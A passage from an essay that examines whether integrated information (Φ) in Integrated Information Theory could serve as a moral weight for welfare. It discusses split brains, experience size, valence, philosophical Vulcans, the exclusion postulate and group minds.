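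The benchmark was a tighter bound that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated numerically. It is the total a system would have if groups of every size could simultaneously do what the design allows for groups of one size. For distinctions, this benchmark grows almost exactly as 2^N, without the extra factor of N². In systems of four to eight units, the design came very close to it. The design's relations also came close to their own benchmark, which grows as 2^(2^N). Zaeemzadeh and Tononi don't report that the random tables or the Hamming system came this close. Deterministic tables generally had higher distinction totals than noisy ones. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi think the benchmark for distinctions may hold for every system, but they haven't proved it.

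Explicit designs achieve this steep growth, so it is not just an artefact. The design with the highest total reaches it when every unit is off, and the units stay off forever if nothing disturbs them. Anyone trying to build a machine with very high Φ could start from such a design, though these calculations show only that the totals are high, not that the system meets IIT's other requirements for being a conscious subject.

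### Large networks and the cortex

A large network need not be highly integrated. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, studied model networks of infinite size in which units influence each other with uniform strength. In the simplest model, integrated information stayed finite at almost every strength of influence and grew without limit only near a critical point, where the units just begin to line up with each other. Their measure, modified from an earlier version of IIT, considers only effects and doesn't count relations, so the result sets no limit on Φ in version 4.0. But it suggests that a network's integration can depend on the precise strength of influence between its units as well as on its size.

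Zaeemzadeh and Tononi nevertheless expect "hyper-astronomical" values of Φ in parts of the human brain. Their candidate is the densely connected, grid-like network towards the back and centre of the cortex, where they think many units form a single complex. They expect the cerebellum, much of the prefrontal cortex and today's computers to break up into many small complexes, each with very low Φ.

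This is a conjecture that the bounds alone cannot establish. It holds only if a large part of the cortex forms one complex, with enough overlapping distinctions for Φ to grow steeply despite noise and redundancy. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and note that nobody has computed it for one. If the conjecture is right, comparing two people under proportional weights would require knowing their Φ with extraordinary precision, but nobody yet knows even how many digits either value has.

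## Whether a larger experience holds more welfare

A larger system can support an experience with far more structure, but the added structure matters morally only if it means more is at stake for whoever has the experience. In *Experience size* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell argues that more is often at stake in larger experiences. He thinks one of two equally intense pains can be worse because it fills a larger experience.

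### Size and intensity

Trammell uses "experience" to mean everything one subject feels at a single moment, including sights, sounds, pressure on the skin and any inner monologue. The size of an experience is how far all this extends. Closing one eye gives a rough idea of what a smaller experience would be like, although darkness fills some of the missing part. Surgery that gives sight to a blind eye is a clearer example, because the patient sees everything she saw before and more, and what she could already see doesn't shrink to make room.

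Bodily feelings work the same way. Someone whose arms ache equally feels worse than she would if only one ached. If a doctor numbs one of her arms, she feels better even though the other hurts as much as before, so her pain has become smaller but no less intense.

Trammell concludes that different parts of an experience can have their own intensities, and that welfare adds up across these parts much as it does across people. Making one part feel better without making any other part feel worse raises the welfare of the whole. The simplest version, which he favours, is a sum over parts of equal size. His argument doesn't depend on this version, and it allows that two aching arms might be only 1.5 times as bad as one. One ache may also dull or sharpen the other.

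The claim that a larger experience holds more welfare is a claim about welfare ranges. The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes its welfare ranges as essentially estimates of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's. Trammell thinks this leaves out the size of the experience. Fruit flies apparently show symptoms resembling depression, but even if a fly's depression were as intense as a person's, the fly might have less experience for it to fill.

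A commenter, Camille, objected that this seems to make a deaf person's welfare count for less than a hearing person's. Trammell replied that the brain often adapts to a loss by devoting more to the remaining senses, so deaf people may well have a greater capacity for welfare overall than hearing people. He therefore uses the example of someone who has just lost an arm, whose brain has had no time to adjust. He accepts that an ice bath would be less bad for that person than for someone with both arms.

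### A brain cut in two

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Trammell and Fischer agree that this produces two streams of experience, each containing the sensations from one side of the body, and both are willing to call these two people. They disagree about how much welfare is at stake when the patient gets into an ice bath.

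According to Trammell, who discussed the question with him at length, Fischer thinks each of the two people can feel pleasure and pain about as intensely as the original person could. Each loses only a little, because some sophisticated feelings may need both hemispheres. If each keeps 0.99 of the original capacity for welfare, they have 1.98 between them. Trammell thinks each experience is about half as large, so the total is about 0.99. (The case they discussed was burning alive, and Trammell assumes that Fischer would treat the ice bath similarly.)

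The best evidence for Fischer's side is that a patient who loses one hemisphere is still clearly lucid and conscious, despite some difficulties, as iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* explains. It would be surprising if her toothaches now mattered half as much. Trammell could reply that a toothache may fill as much of her experience as before, and that his halving applies to a harm spread over the whole body.

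Trammell objects that, on Fischer's view, cutting a brain creates value or disvalue from nothing. If one cut nearly doubles the capacity for welfare, further cuts might raise it again, yet enough cuts would leave only a heap of neurons with no welfare at all. This is odd, but perhaps less odd than it sounds. If the surgeon really has turned one person into two, the total rises because a second person can now feel cold.

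Both men may be wrong about the number of subjects in a split-brain patient. Joe Gottlieb, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, puts the probability that there is more than one at no more than 0.1. If the probability is 0.1 and a patient with one subject counts as 1, even Fischer's figure gives an expected total of about 1.1.

### What happens to Φ

In the comments on his post, Trammell asked whether, according to IIT, two separated hemispheres have more or less experience than an intact brain. The upper bounds on integrated information partly answer this. Here are the bounds for the earlier example of a ten-unit complex that splits into two five-unit ones.

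| Upper limit | One complex of ten | Two complexes of five, added together |
|---|---|---|
| φs | 90 | 40 |
| Number of distinctions | 1,023 | 62 |
| Sum of all φd | 51,200 | 800 |
| Number of relations | about 2^1023 | about 2^32 |

Every limit falls by more than half. This fits Trammell's suspicion that cutting a brain apart should not add to the experience it supports, but the size of the loss is very different from his 0.99. The limit on Φ depends overwhelmingly on relations, and their number falls by a factor of about 2^991. If brains were close to these limits and weight were proportional to Φ, one surgical cut could remove almost all the moral importance of a patient's pain, even though both halves of the brain would still feel the cold of the ice.

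*On moral scaling laws* considers rules on which moral weight grows as a power of brain size, and the exponents show how far apart these positions are. If each hemisphere is half the size of the whole brain, Fischer's figures correspond to an exponent of about 0.01 and Trammell's to about 1.01. With an exponent of 2, the two halves together would have half the weight of the whole. Matching the fall in the number of relations would require an exponent of 992.

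These are only limits, and a real system can behave differently. The six-unit ring described earlier has a Φ of 7.65 when one unit is on and five are off. Cutting the two links between its halves leaves two one-way chains of three units, which have no integration, so no subject remains. But if the experimenter also joins the loose ends of each chain, the result is two rings of three units whose Φ values add up to exactly 7.65.

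In other states, the total changes. Each unit supports a relation if the units on either side of it are in the same state.

- Three neighbouring units are on and the other three are off: only two units support a relation, so Φ is 6.69. If the split leaves one ring entirely on and the other entirely off, all six do, and the total rises to 8.60.
- Every second unit is on: all six units support a relation, so Φ starts at 8.60. Only two do after the split, and the total falls to 6.69.

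Trammell's question therefore has no general answer under IIT. Splitting a system can destroy all its Φ, leave the total unchanged or raise it, depending on the wiring and the state. A hemisphere has many loops of its own, so it resembles the closed rings more than the chains. Splitting a brain would cause the enormous losses in the table only if its two halves shared a huge number of overlapping distinctions, and nobody knows whether the halves of a human brain do.

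### Relative strength and the location of pain

In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Brian Tomasik suggests that what matters may be how strong a signal is relative to everything else in the same mind. Stubbing a toe may activate more neural tissue in a person than a fatal electric shock does in a fruit fly, even though the stubbed toe is trivial to the person and the shock is "the most overwhelming thing in the world" to the fly.

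Tomasik illustrates this with Harry, a human, and Sam, a snail. Harry is exercising to music when 50 of his neurons signal pain in his knee, while his brain generates 500 signals of enjoyment. He barely notices the pain. Sam receives 50 pain signals from an electric shock and only 5 signals of enjoyment, and he recoils at once. The number of pain signals is the same, but the shock is far worse for Sam than the sore knee is for Harry.

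Carl Shulman replied that if all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still make most of the same choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and richer. That would suggest absolute strength matters too. Tomasik answered that Harry would be comparing his new feelings with his own starting point, and that Sam would report the same thing if his feelings became weaker.

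If only relative strength matters, the size of the whole experience is irrelevant, and there is no case for weighting by Φ. Tomasik doesn't fully accept this view. If a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instruction a computer will need next, counts as a very simple agent, then every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Yet hardly anyone would compare this to a zebra being torn apart. Tomasik is undecided, but he is confident that neither strict equality nor weighting by size alone is quite right.

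Trammell thinks the relative view makes the same mistake as supposing that everything looks bigger to a person with one eye. In his view, overwhelming a small experience is less bad because there is less of it to overwhelm.

In the comments on Trammell's post, Michael St Jules, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, raises a more basic doubt about whether the unpleasantness of pain has locations, although he thinks the evidence hasn't settled this. He distinguishes the unpleasantness from pain's sensory part, which has locations as the visual field does, and from its motivational part, which pulls attention to the injury. Some of the same brain structures are active in physical pain, in the pain of rejection and in distress at someone else's injury, and the last two may have no bodily location. It would also be wasteful for the brain to map every location a second time just to add unpleasantness.

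If St Jules is right, a larger sensory field gives more detail about what hurts and where, but doesn't necessarily contain more suffering. A sum like Φ would increase with that detail even if the unpleasantness stayed the same.

Trammell replied that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not in the other, and that anyone who calls this an illusion needs strong evidence. Feeling that one hand hurts may also guide behaviour better than feeling bad in general. St Jules doesn't think the location is an illusion, but he attributes it to the sensory part and thinks attention guides behaviour. They disagree less about another possibility St Jules raised, that the size of attention matters more than the size of the whole experience. Trammell compares attention to a spotlight on a wall. Once red dots fill the lit area, adding more in the shadows makes little difference. He finds this reasonable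 but doubts that the spotlight is so narrow, because if all of him except one arm were in an ice bath, he would still care about keeping that arm out.

### The whole experience or the painful part

Most of what is in an experience at any moment has nothing to do with a particular pain. Tomasik makes a similar point about brains by imagining a human brain as a million components, each the size of an insect's brain. At a typical moment 100,000 of them are suffering, and a punch in the face raises the number to 200,000. The punch makes only a tenth of the components start suffering, because the rest of the brain carries on much as before. His figures are invented, but they suggest that the suffering caused by a given injury need not be proportional to the size of the brain.

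A defender of a Φ weight therefore has to decide whether to use the Φ of the whole experience or only of the part that hurts. Suppose a woman with a toothache is lying in a dark room. Her experience has 20 distinctions, five of which make up the toothache, and all 20 overlap. She opens the curtains, and the view adds ten more distinctions, which overlap with one another and with all the rest. The toothache feels exactly as bad as before. (The numbers are made up, and the example takes for granted that some distinctions can make up a pain.) Counting relations as a stand-in for Φ gives these figures:

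| Relations counted | Curtains closed | Curtains open |
|---|---|---|
| All relations in the experience | 1,048,575 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Relations that include any part of the toothache | 1,015,808 | 1,040,187,392 |
| Relations entirely within the toothache | 31 | 31 |

Weighting by the whole experience makes the toothache matter about a thousand times more because the woman can see out of the window. Counting every relation that involves the toothache barely helps, since nearly all the relations in the experience involve it. Only the last count is the same whether the curtains are open or closed. The toothache may well be worse with the curtains open because it spoils the view, but then her welfare would be lower, and the example assumed that it wasn't.

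Using only the painful part is much closer to Trammell's idea but doesn't quite match it. If one aching arm involves five overlapping distinctions, there are 31 relations within the ache. If the other arm aches in the same way and all ten distinctions overlap, there are 1,023. Two aching arms would then be 33 times as bad as one, whereas Trammell expects about twice as bad. Counting distinctions instead of relations would make them exactly twice as bad.

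Even then, if the size of the painful part helps determine how bad the pain is, that size belongs in the welfare figure, and using it again in the multiplier would be the double counting described earlier.

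## Phi and the difference between pleasure and pain

Weighting only the painful part of an experience requires identifying that part. Φ can't be used to do this, because its calculation doesn't distinguish pleasure from pain.

Albantakis and colleagues left affect out of the axioms because people can conceive of experiences without it, and they add that people sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. In *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2025) find it easy to conceive of an experience without pain, and only a little harder to conceive of one without any emotion.

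Such properties are accidental in IIT's terms, but the theory still has to explain them by the structure of distinctions and relations alone. If the theory is right, the difference between bliss and agony must therefore be in that structure.

### A quantity without a sign

Φ is never negative, because each φ value in the sum measures a loss and the smallest possible loss is zero. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) describes Φ as the quantity of "feeling", which there means how any experience feels, including the sight of a blue wall, and not only pleasure and pain.

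*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), which predates version 4.0 of the theory, treats an experience as a point in an abstract space and defines Φ as the point's norm, roughly its distance from the origin. Dividing the experience by Φ leaves its quality. Pleasure and pain differ in quality, so Φ omits this difference, just as knowing that someone walked five miles leaves out whether they went north or south.

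Imagine three minds, each with a Φ of 1,000. The first is in bliss, the second is in agony, and the third feels neither good nor bad. If we could bring only one of them into existence, Φ would give us no reason to prefer one over another. Any function of Φ would also assign all three the same weight.

Φ gives sensible answers here when used as a multiplier, but only because the valences supply the sign. If the three minds have valences of +10, −10 and 0, their weighted values under f(Φ) = Φ are +10,000, −10,000 and 0, and the ranking comes entirely from the valences. A defender of a Φ weight therefore needs a separate measure of valence, with a sign and a zero point, before the weight is useful.

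### Hard cases for the multiplier

A mind that feels neither good nor bad contributes nothing to a weighted total of pleasure and pain, whatever its Φ. IIT allows such a mind to have a very high Φ. Silent units that could fire still add to the structure, so a cortex where almost nothing is firing could have an experience. The six-unit ring described earlier has a Φ of 8.60 when every unit is off, compared with 7.65 when one is on.

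Some people report a pure sense of extension in deep meditation, an experience that might contain no objects, sounds or thoughts. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) suggest in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* that the role of inactive units may bear on this experience. Tononi and Boly think that even pure darkness and silence must be immensely rich to feel the way they do, so on their view the meditative state would also have a great deal of structure. If welfare is multiplied by Phi, a meditator's enjoyment of this state counts for a lot, but the state adds nothing to the total if she is indifferent to it.

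That seems reasonable until the feeling is slightly different from zero. The figures below are invented.

| Mind | Φ | Valence | f(Φ) = Φ | f(Φ) = √Φ | f(Φ) = 1 + log₁₀ Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and neutral | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large and faintly irritated | 1,000,000 | −0.01 | −10,000 | −10 | −0.07 |
| Small and wholly in pain | 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under proportional weights, the large mind counts for nothing until it is faintly irritated, and then its irritation outweighs the agony of 999 small minds. Under square-root weights, its irritation matters as much as the agony of one small mind. Under logarithmic weights, it would take 143 such irritations to outweigh that agony.

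A small error in placing the zero point of welfare can also cause trouble when a mind has very high Φ. Suppose an experience that we score as neutral is in fact slightly unpleasant, at −0.01. In an unweighted sum over the same beings, correcting everyone's score by the same amount changes every option equally, so the error doesn't affect the ranking. The same is true of a weighted sum if each being's Φ is the same in every option. But Φ changes with a system's state. If one option leaves a mind's Φ at 1,000 and another raises it to 1,000,000, then under proportional weights the correction is −10 in the first and −10,000 in the second. A weighted sum may therefore need a much more accurate measure of valence than an unweighted one.

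Weighting welfare by Φ also implies that lowering the Φ of everyone who is suffering would improve the total, even if their suffering felt just as bad afterwards. An anaesthetic is worth having because it makes an operation hurt less, so it is hard to see why a patient should want one that reduces only the weight of her pain in the total.

### Whether a mind without feelings matters

Assigning zero to the neutral mind assumes that a being without pleasure or pain has no welfare. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. His example is a "philosophical Vulcan", a more extreme version of the unemotional characters in Star Trek. She perceives, thinks and acts consciously. She may want to advance science or help her family, but she never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human, and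 monstrous to kill one Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

Chalmers supports this with an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. Suppose Vulcans don't matter at all. If a woman with very faint feelings matters as much as anyone else, then a tiny amount of feeling makes an enormous moral difference between her and a Vulcan. If she matters only a fraction as much, then people with muted emotions matter far less than everyone else, which he also finds monstrous. Someone who sums pleasures and pains could accept that there is less reason to treat a toothache that barely hurts, but it is much harder to accept that there is less reason to save someone from drowning because their emotions are muted.

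Narrow sentientists, who think only beings capable of good or bad feelings have moral status, have several replies, and Chalmers discusses those of Declan Smithies in detail. Smithies borrows the case of Radioman, who has a brute disposition to turn on any radio he sees, but not because he wants to hear the news or enjoy the music. Radioman seems to have no good reason to turn the radios on, and Smithies thinks that without feelings nobody has a justifying reason to do anything. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan is quite different, because she does research to advance science, which she judges important. He also points out that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other.

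Smithies also suggests that we confuse a Vulcan with something like a forest, which may matter because of its effects on others. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad even if it affected nobody else. The dispute depends heavily on whether someone can have a stake in a goal when success and failure feel the same to her.

If narrow sentientism is right, Φ can't determine moral status, because a being could have a huge Φ and no capacity to feel good or bad. Φ could still be used to weight the pleasure and pain of beings that do have this capacity. If Chalmers is right, a Φ above zero might be enough for some moral status, and Φ could weight a kind of welfare that includes more than pleasure and pain. Suppose a Vulcan, who feels neither, gains 5 units of welfare by achieving her goals. If welfare is multiplied by Φ and hers is 1,000, her success would add 5,000 to the total,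 though it would add nothing to a sum of pleasures.

Yet Chalmers's own view fits badly with giving more weight to more consciousness. He says a Vulcan's experience is much poorer than a typical human's, but he still thinks her life matters about as much. He is attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status, while conscious thought gives it full status. On that view, the kind of consciousness matters more than the amount. A creature with a vast visual field and no thoughts might have more Φ than a creature that thinks, but a lower moral status.

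Chalmers is much less sure about a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. He is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, while Smithies thinks it has none. Both treat the blob's experience as very simple. But if even an experience of darkness is immensely rich, an experience of brightness could be too, and IIT might assign the blob a high Φ.

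Even a threshold at zero is open to doubt, because giving no weight to systems with Φ = 0 leaves no room for caution about whether they matter. Chalmers considers philosophical zombies, which are as much like humans as possible but have no experience. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. His intuitions are unclear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice he would let the chicken die. He thinks it is reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken.

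### Value from the rest of the experience

Joshua Shepherd, in *The moral status of conscious subjects*, gives the structure of experience a larger role. He agrees with narrow sentientists that a mental life without affect has no value of its own. Following Andrew Lee, he imagines two otherwise empty worlds, one whose only inhabitant experiences a slight brightness and one whose only inhabitant experiences nothing, and he doesn't think the first is any better. But once an experience contains some affect, Shepherd thinks all its properties contribute to how good or bad it is. For example, watching someone you love suffer is worse than watching a character suffer in a film, even if the feeling of distress is similar.

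Shepherd therefore thinks that a being's capacity for good and bad experiences depends roughly on how rich its experience can be. He divides this richness into three parts:

- size, the number of properties and types of property that can appear across its different experiences;
- complexity, how many of these it can bring together in a single experience;
- coherence, how well its experiences make sense together over time.

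Φ most resembles complexity. It belongs to a system in one state, so it doesn't directly measure the range of other experiences a being could have or whether its life forms a coherent story. Even the resemblance to complexity is doubtful. When someone watches a distressing scene, a loved one's presence in it makes the distress worse because of what she means to the person watching, whereas Φ would rise just as readily with extra detail in the wallpaper.

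Shepherd also gives an example that suggests how Φ could mislead. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that spiders may have sophisticated perception but little motivating feeling, and that gastropods, such as snails and slugs, may be the reverse. Someone who accepts Shepherd's account might protect gastropods first, but a ranking by Φ would put spiders first if their complex perception gives them a higher Φ.

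If Shepherd is right, richness belongs in the welfare range, and a Φ multiplier would count it twice. He also claims only a rough correspondence between richness and value, which is too weak to justify weighting welfare by ratios of Φ.

Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* casts doubt on all these positions by arguing that if the mind is entirely material, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance, whether or not it feels good or bad. Φ would then not be justified as a moral weight, even if it measured consciousness perfectly. IIT's supporters can reject the premise that the mind is entirely material, because they hold that experience is what fundamentally exists and that physical description is a way of accounting for it.

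### Looking for valence in the structure

If pleasure and pain each have a characteristic structure, researchers might one day be able to tell them apart using the same distinctions and relations they sum to get Φ. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi compare this kind of research to chemistry, with distinctions as the atoms and relations as the bonds. Their most developed accounts are of space and time. The distinctions that make up felt space have their cause and effect on the same units, while those that make up felt time have them on different units.

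Pain is much harder to break down by introspection. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi conjecture that the painfulness of a prick, like a colour or the pitch of a tone, comes from a small, densely connected group of units. The experience of a bee sting would be a compound, perhaps of a burning quality, a place in the body, a duration, a negative valence and an urge to withdraw.

This is a reasonable guess at what needs explaining, and some clinical evidence fits it. People with pain asymbolia still sense pain but no longer find it unpleasant. If valence is one component among several, damage might remove it and leave the others. But Grasso, Hendren and Tononi don't specify what makes that component negative, or how it differs from the corresponding part of a pleasure. They predict that changing the structure should change the experience even if neural activity stays comparable. They describe tests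 of this for space, time and objects, but not for valence, and call their account of such qualities a proof of concept.

Michael Johnson offered a more definite answer in *Principia Qualia* (2016). He thinks IIT is flawed and incomplete, but he shares its aim of describing each experience as a mathematical object. He hypothesizes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience is. Among equally conscious brain states, the more pleasant ones should therefore have more regular patterns, which should make recordings of them easier to compress. Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly, since that would require working out the mathematical object for at least one real experience.

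The six-unit ring shows how much the hypothesis leaves open. Suppose for illustration that the ring had experiences and that IIT's structure were the right object. We can then count symmetries as the ways of rearranging the ring's six distinctions that leave the pattern of relations unchanged, which gives the following figures.

| State of the ring | Φ | Symmetries, ignoring on and off | Symmetries, keeping on and off separate |
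|---|---|---|---|
| All units off | 8.60 | 18 | 18 |
| One unit on | 7.65 | 3 | 3 |
| Three neighbouring units on | 6.69 | 4 | 1 |

The hypothesis needs a rule for whether to ignore the difference between on and off, because that choice determines whether the ring feels better with one unit on or with three. Like Φ, a count of symmetries is never negative, so we would still need to know how many symmetries make an experience neutral. Larger structures can also have far more symmetries, so multiplying the number of symmetries by Φ might count size twice.

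Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that few people enjoy staring at a blank white wall for long, though it is about as symmetrical as anything a person can see. Boredom may disrupt the symmetry of the experience as a whole, as a defender could argue, but this can't count in the hypothesis's favour until someone can measure that symmetry without first asking whether the person is bored.

In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026), David Balduzzi, who earlier worked with Tononi, looks for valence in change. He thinks a structure by itself is neither good nor bad for anything because it has nothing at stake, whereas an organism will run down and die unless it acts.

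Balduzzi starts with how responsive a system is, meaning how strongly its actions, including the firing of neurons, change when its internal settings change slightly. Let λ be the logarithm of this responsiveness, which falls towards minus infinity as the system approaches death. The organism also has internal signals about its condition, such as those from pain receptors and energy reserves. Valence, v, is the rate at which λ changes because of these signals:

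v = Σ (∂λ/∂rₖ) × (drₖ/dt)

where rₖ is the strength of one internal signal. Each term multiplies how much λ depends on that signal by how fast the signal is changing. Moving away from death feels good and moving towards it feels bad, but only to the extent that the internal signals produce the change.

This gives valence a sign and a zero point. The logarithm also makes the same loss worse for a system whose responsiveness is already low. A fall in responsiveness from 1 to 0.9 lowers λ by about 0.11, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69.

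The requirement for internal signals explains why a stroke can destroy a large area of cortex without hurting, while a small lesion on the pathways from the body can cause severe pain. It also explains why general anaesthesia doesn't feel terrible, even though responsiveness drops very quickly. Balduzzi built a simulated body to test whether his formula reproduces such patterns. When he blocked the signal from its energy reserve, the reserve ran down without any negative valence. When he drove the signal artificially, the body registered hunger even though the reserve was full. The formula can therefore fit several known facts together, but this is weak evidence that it describes what anyone feels, because we can't independently check what, if anything, a simulated body feels.

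Steady pain seems hard to fit into this account. According to Balduzzi, a system holding steady has a valence of about zero, however close to death it is. Yet a toothache that stays the same for an hour is unpleasant for the whole hour. Perhaps the underlying signals keep changing, but the account would need to show that they do, and in the right direction.

If Balduzzi is right, a machine that relies on an outside power supply and does nothing to keep itself going has no valence. It would add zero to a sum of weighted pleasures and pains, however high its Φ.

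## How many subjects the exclusion postulate leaves to count

A welfare total has one term for each subject, so calculating it requires a list of subjects as well as their weights. Listing the subjects seems easy for people and dogs, since we can count one per body. It is harder for a theory that starts from neurons or logic gates, because any one neuron belongs to an enormous number of groups of different sizes, many of which are integrated to some degree.

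IIT's exclusion postulate determines which subjects to count. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φs is conscious, so no subject contains another or shares parts with one. If a woman's visual cortex is part of her complex, it has no experience of its own.

### The case for exclusion

Albantakis and colleagues describe someone waking up and seeing a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience includes the whole scene in front of them, not just its left half, and it doesn't include the wall behind their head. They infer that whatever supports the experience must have an equally definite border. To decide where that border falls, they use a principle of maximal existence, which says that among candidate sets of units, the one that exists the most is the one that exists. φs measures how far a set exists as one thing. They argue that if a high φs is the reason to count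 one set as a single entity, it is also the reason not to count competing sets that overlap with it.

*Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection* (Schwitzgebel 2012) identifies two further arguments in Tononi's work. One appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more things than we need. The other is that it seems absurd for a third mind to appear whenever two people talk. In a note from 2010, Tononi also mentioned binocular rivalry. When a person's two eyes see different pictures, she usually sees one picture and then the other. This suggests that the subject who reports what she sees experiences one picture at a time, but her report wouldn't reveal a second subject in the same brain that had no control over speech.

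Exclusion also suits a welfare sum, because each toothache belongs to one subject and counts once.

The philosopher Tim Bayne has argued that some of IIT's axioms are not self-evident, while others are not substantive enough to constrain a theory of consciousness. The edge of the visual field shows why one might doubt the exclusion axiom. Few people could say exactly where their visual field ends, and it is hard to tell by looking whether it has a sharp edge they can't locate or no sharp edge at all.

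Experiences could overlap even if each has a definite border, just as two countries with precise borders can both include the same island. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, also finds the relationship between the exclusion axiom and the exclusion postulate unclear.

Schwitzgebel isn't persuaded by the other arguments either. He finds it odd that Tononi credits a photodiode, a simple light sensor, with a tiny amount of consciousness but considers a tiny amount absurd in a pair of people. He also thinks Occam's razor is hard to apply to parts and wholes. For example, if we accept that there is a proton and an electron, it is unclear whether the hydrogen atom they make up is an unnecessary extra.

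Exclusion fits awkwardly with IIT's own claim that an experience exists for itself. If a conscious set of units becomes part of a larger, more integrated set, it stops being conscious because of its surroundings, even if the causes and effects inside it stay the same.

### Elections and tiny organisms

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. If the exclusion postulate is true, every voter then loses consciousness. Because exclusion depends only on which system is more integrated, a single postal vote could cause this loss, although no voter would say or do anything differently.

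An ordinary election wouldn't have this effect, because ballots travel one way, from the voters to the count, and a one-way network has a φs of zero. The results would have to feed back to the voters and influence what they did next. Schwitzgebel allows for this by supposing that the election is organised in the right way, and his objection requires only that such an election be possible.

He takes another example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which tiny conscious organisms take over the work of someone's neurons. In Schwitzgebel's 2012 version, a single organism is enough to make the person unconscious. That doesn't follow in version 4.0. An organism with a higher φs than the brain excludes every other set that includes any of its parts, but the search then continues among the remaining neurons, which may form a complex only slightly smaller than before. The person disappears only if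 organisms replace so many neurons that the rest no longer form a complex of any size. But if moral weight is proportional to Phi, even a slight reduction in the complex's size could be a moral disaster, because losing one unit can reduce the number of possible relations to roughly its square root.

### When φs and Φ disagree

A weighted sum uses φs to decide who is on the list and Φ to decide how much each one counts. These two quantities can rank systems in opposite orders. The rings of copying units described earlier show how this happens. When every unit is off, each adds about 1.43 ibits to Φ, so Φ grows in proportion to the size of the ring. But φs includes the probability that the whole ring enters the expected state, and this probability falls with every unreliable unit. Extending the earlier arithmetic to larger rings gives these values:

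| Units in the ring | φs | Φ with every unit off |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.74 | 8.60 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 143 |

Albantakis and colleagues call this a tension between expansion and dilution. A larger system can specify more, but it also spreads its causal power over more possible states.

Separate rings share no units, but candidates can also overlap. In the next example, which uses invented values, ten units form two halves, A and B, each slightly more integrated than the whole.

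| Candidate | φs | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | 2.00 | 20 |
| Half B | 1.95 | 15 |
| Whole | 1.90 | 1,000,000 |

Exclusion selects A and then B, so the whole is not conscious, although its structure is vastly richer than theirs. If A and B are both in pain and each has a welfare of −5, the total under proportional weights is −5×20 − 5×15 = −175.

An engineer now strengthens one connection between the halves. The whole's φs rises to 2.05, and for simplicity the other values stay the same. The whole becomes the complex, and A and B no longer count as subjects. If the new subject also has a welfare of −5, the weighted total is −5,000,000, more than 28,000 times as bad as before. The unweighted total improves from −10 to −5, because one subject is in pain instead of two. Whether the engineer did any harm therefore depends on which sum is used. With a logarithmic weight, 1 + log₁₀ Φ, the total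 still worsens, but only from about −22 to −35.

A defender could avoid the conflict by using Φ to select subjects as well. But Φ is a sum over a structure, so including more units will often raise it, however loosely they are connected. If subjects were selected by Φ from all sets with a φs above zero, two people who exchanged a few words might count as one subject. φs is much better at detecting weak links, which is a good reason to use it to draw the borders between subjects.

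### People as parts of a group

Version 4.0 has a rule under which a person could become a unit in a larger subject. A collection of smaller units can act as one large unit if its φs is higher than that of any system made from its parts. Its φs doesn't have to be higher than that of the larger system it belongs to, because a unit does not exist as a subject in its own right. A person's complex has a higher φs than any of its parts, so it seems to qualify.

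Suppose a thousand people wear implants that link their brains, and the group's φs rises above that of every member. According to IIT, none of the members then feels anything, even though they go on talking, working and complaining about their toothaches.

If a thousand people each have a weight of 1 and a welfare of 5, the total before the merger is 5,000. If the merged group also has a welfare of 5, the unweighted total falls to 5, which fits the natural judgement that something terrible has happened. Under proportional weights, the total rises if the group's Φ is more than a thousand times a person's. Φ can grow so steeply that a group might easily exceed that threshold. A planner who maximised the weighted total would then have a reason to link people together, provided the resulting group was content.

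How much the members lose may depend on the grain of the group's units. If the units are neurons, the group's experience might include much of what the members used to feel, but if they are whole people, it includes nothing of what went on inside each person.

Ordinary groups are unlikely to merge like this. If each of a thousand people is treated as an on/off unit whose next state is 98 per cent predictable, the probability of predicting everyone correctly is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than two in a billion. There are 999,000 possible one-way connections between them, each adding at most 1 ibit before the total is multiplied by that probability. The group's φs is therefore below 0.002, compared with 1.74 for the six-unit ring.

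The same arithmetic creates a problem for IIT in a brain with billions of noisy neurons, where a few reliable neurons might exclude all the rest. IIT's supporters can reply that the right units may be groups of neurons, which can behave more reliably than single neurons. But this reply may also apply to crowds, which can be more predictable than the individuals in them.

In *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, Engel and Malone (2017) tried to measure integration in real groups. They began with data on 68 groups of four people who had worked together on tasks such as brainstorming, memory tests and word puzzles. Some groups met face to face and others used text chat. Each group had a score for "collective intelligence", a general factor in its performance across the tasks, similar to the one that intelligence tests measure in individuals.

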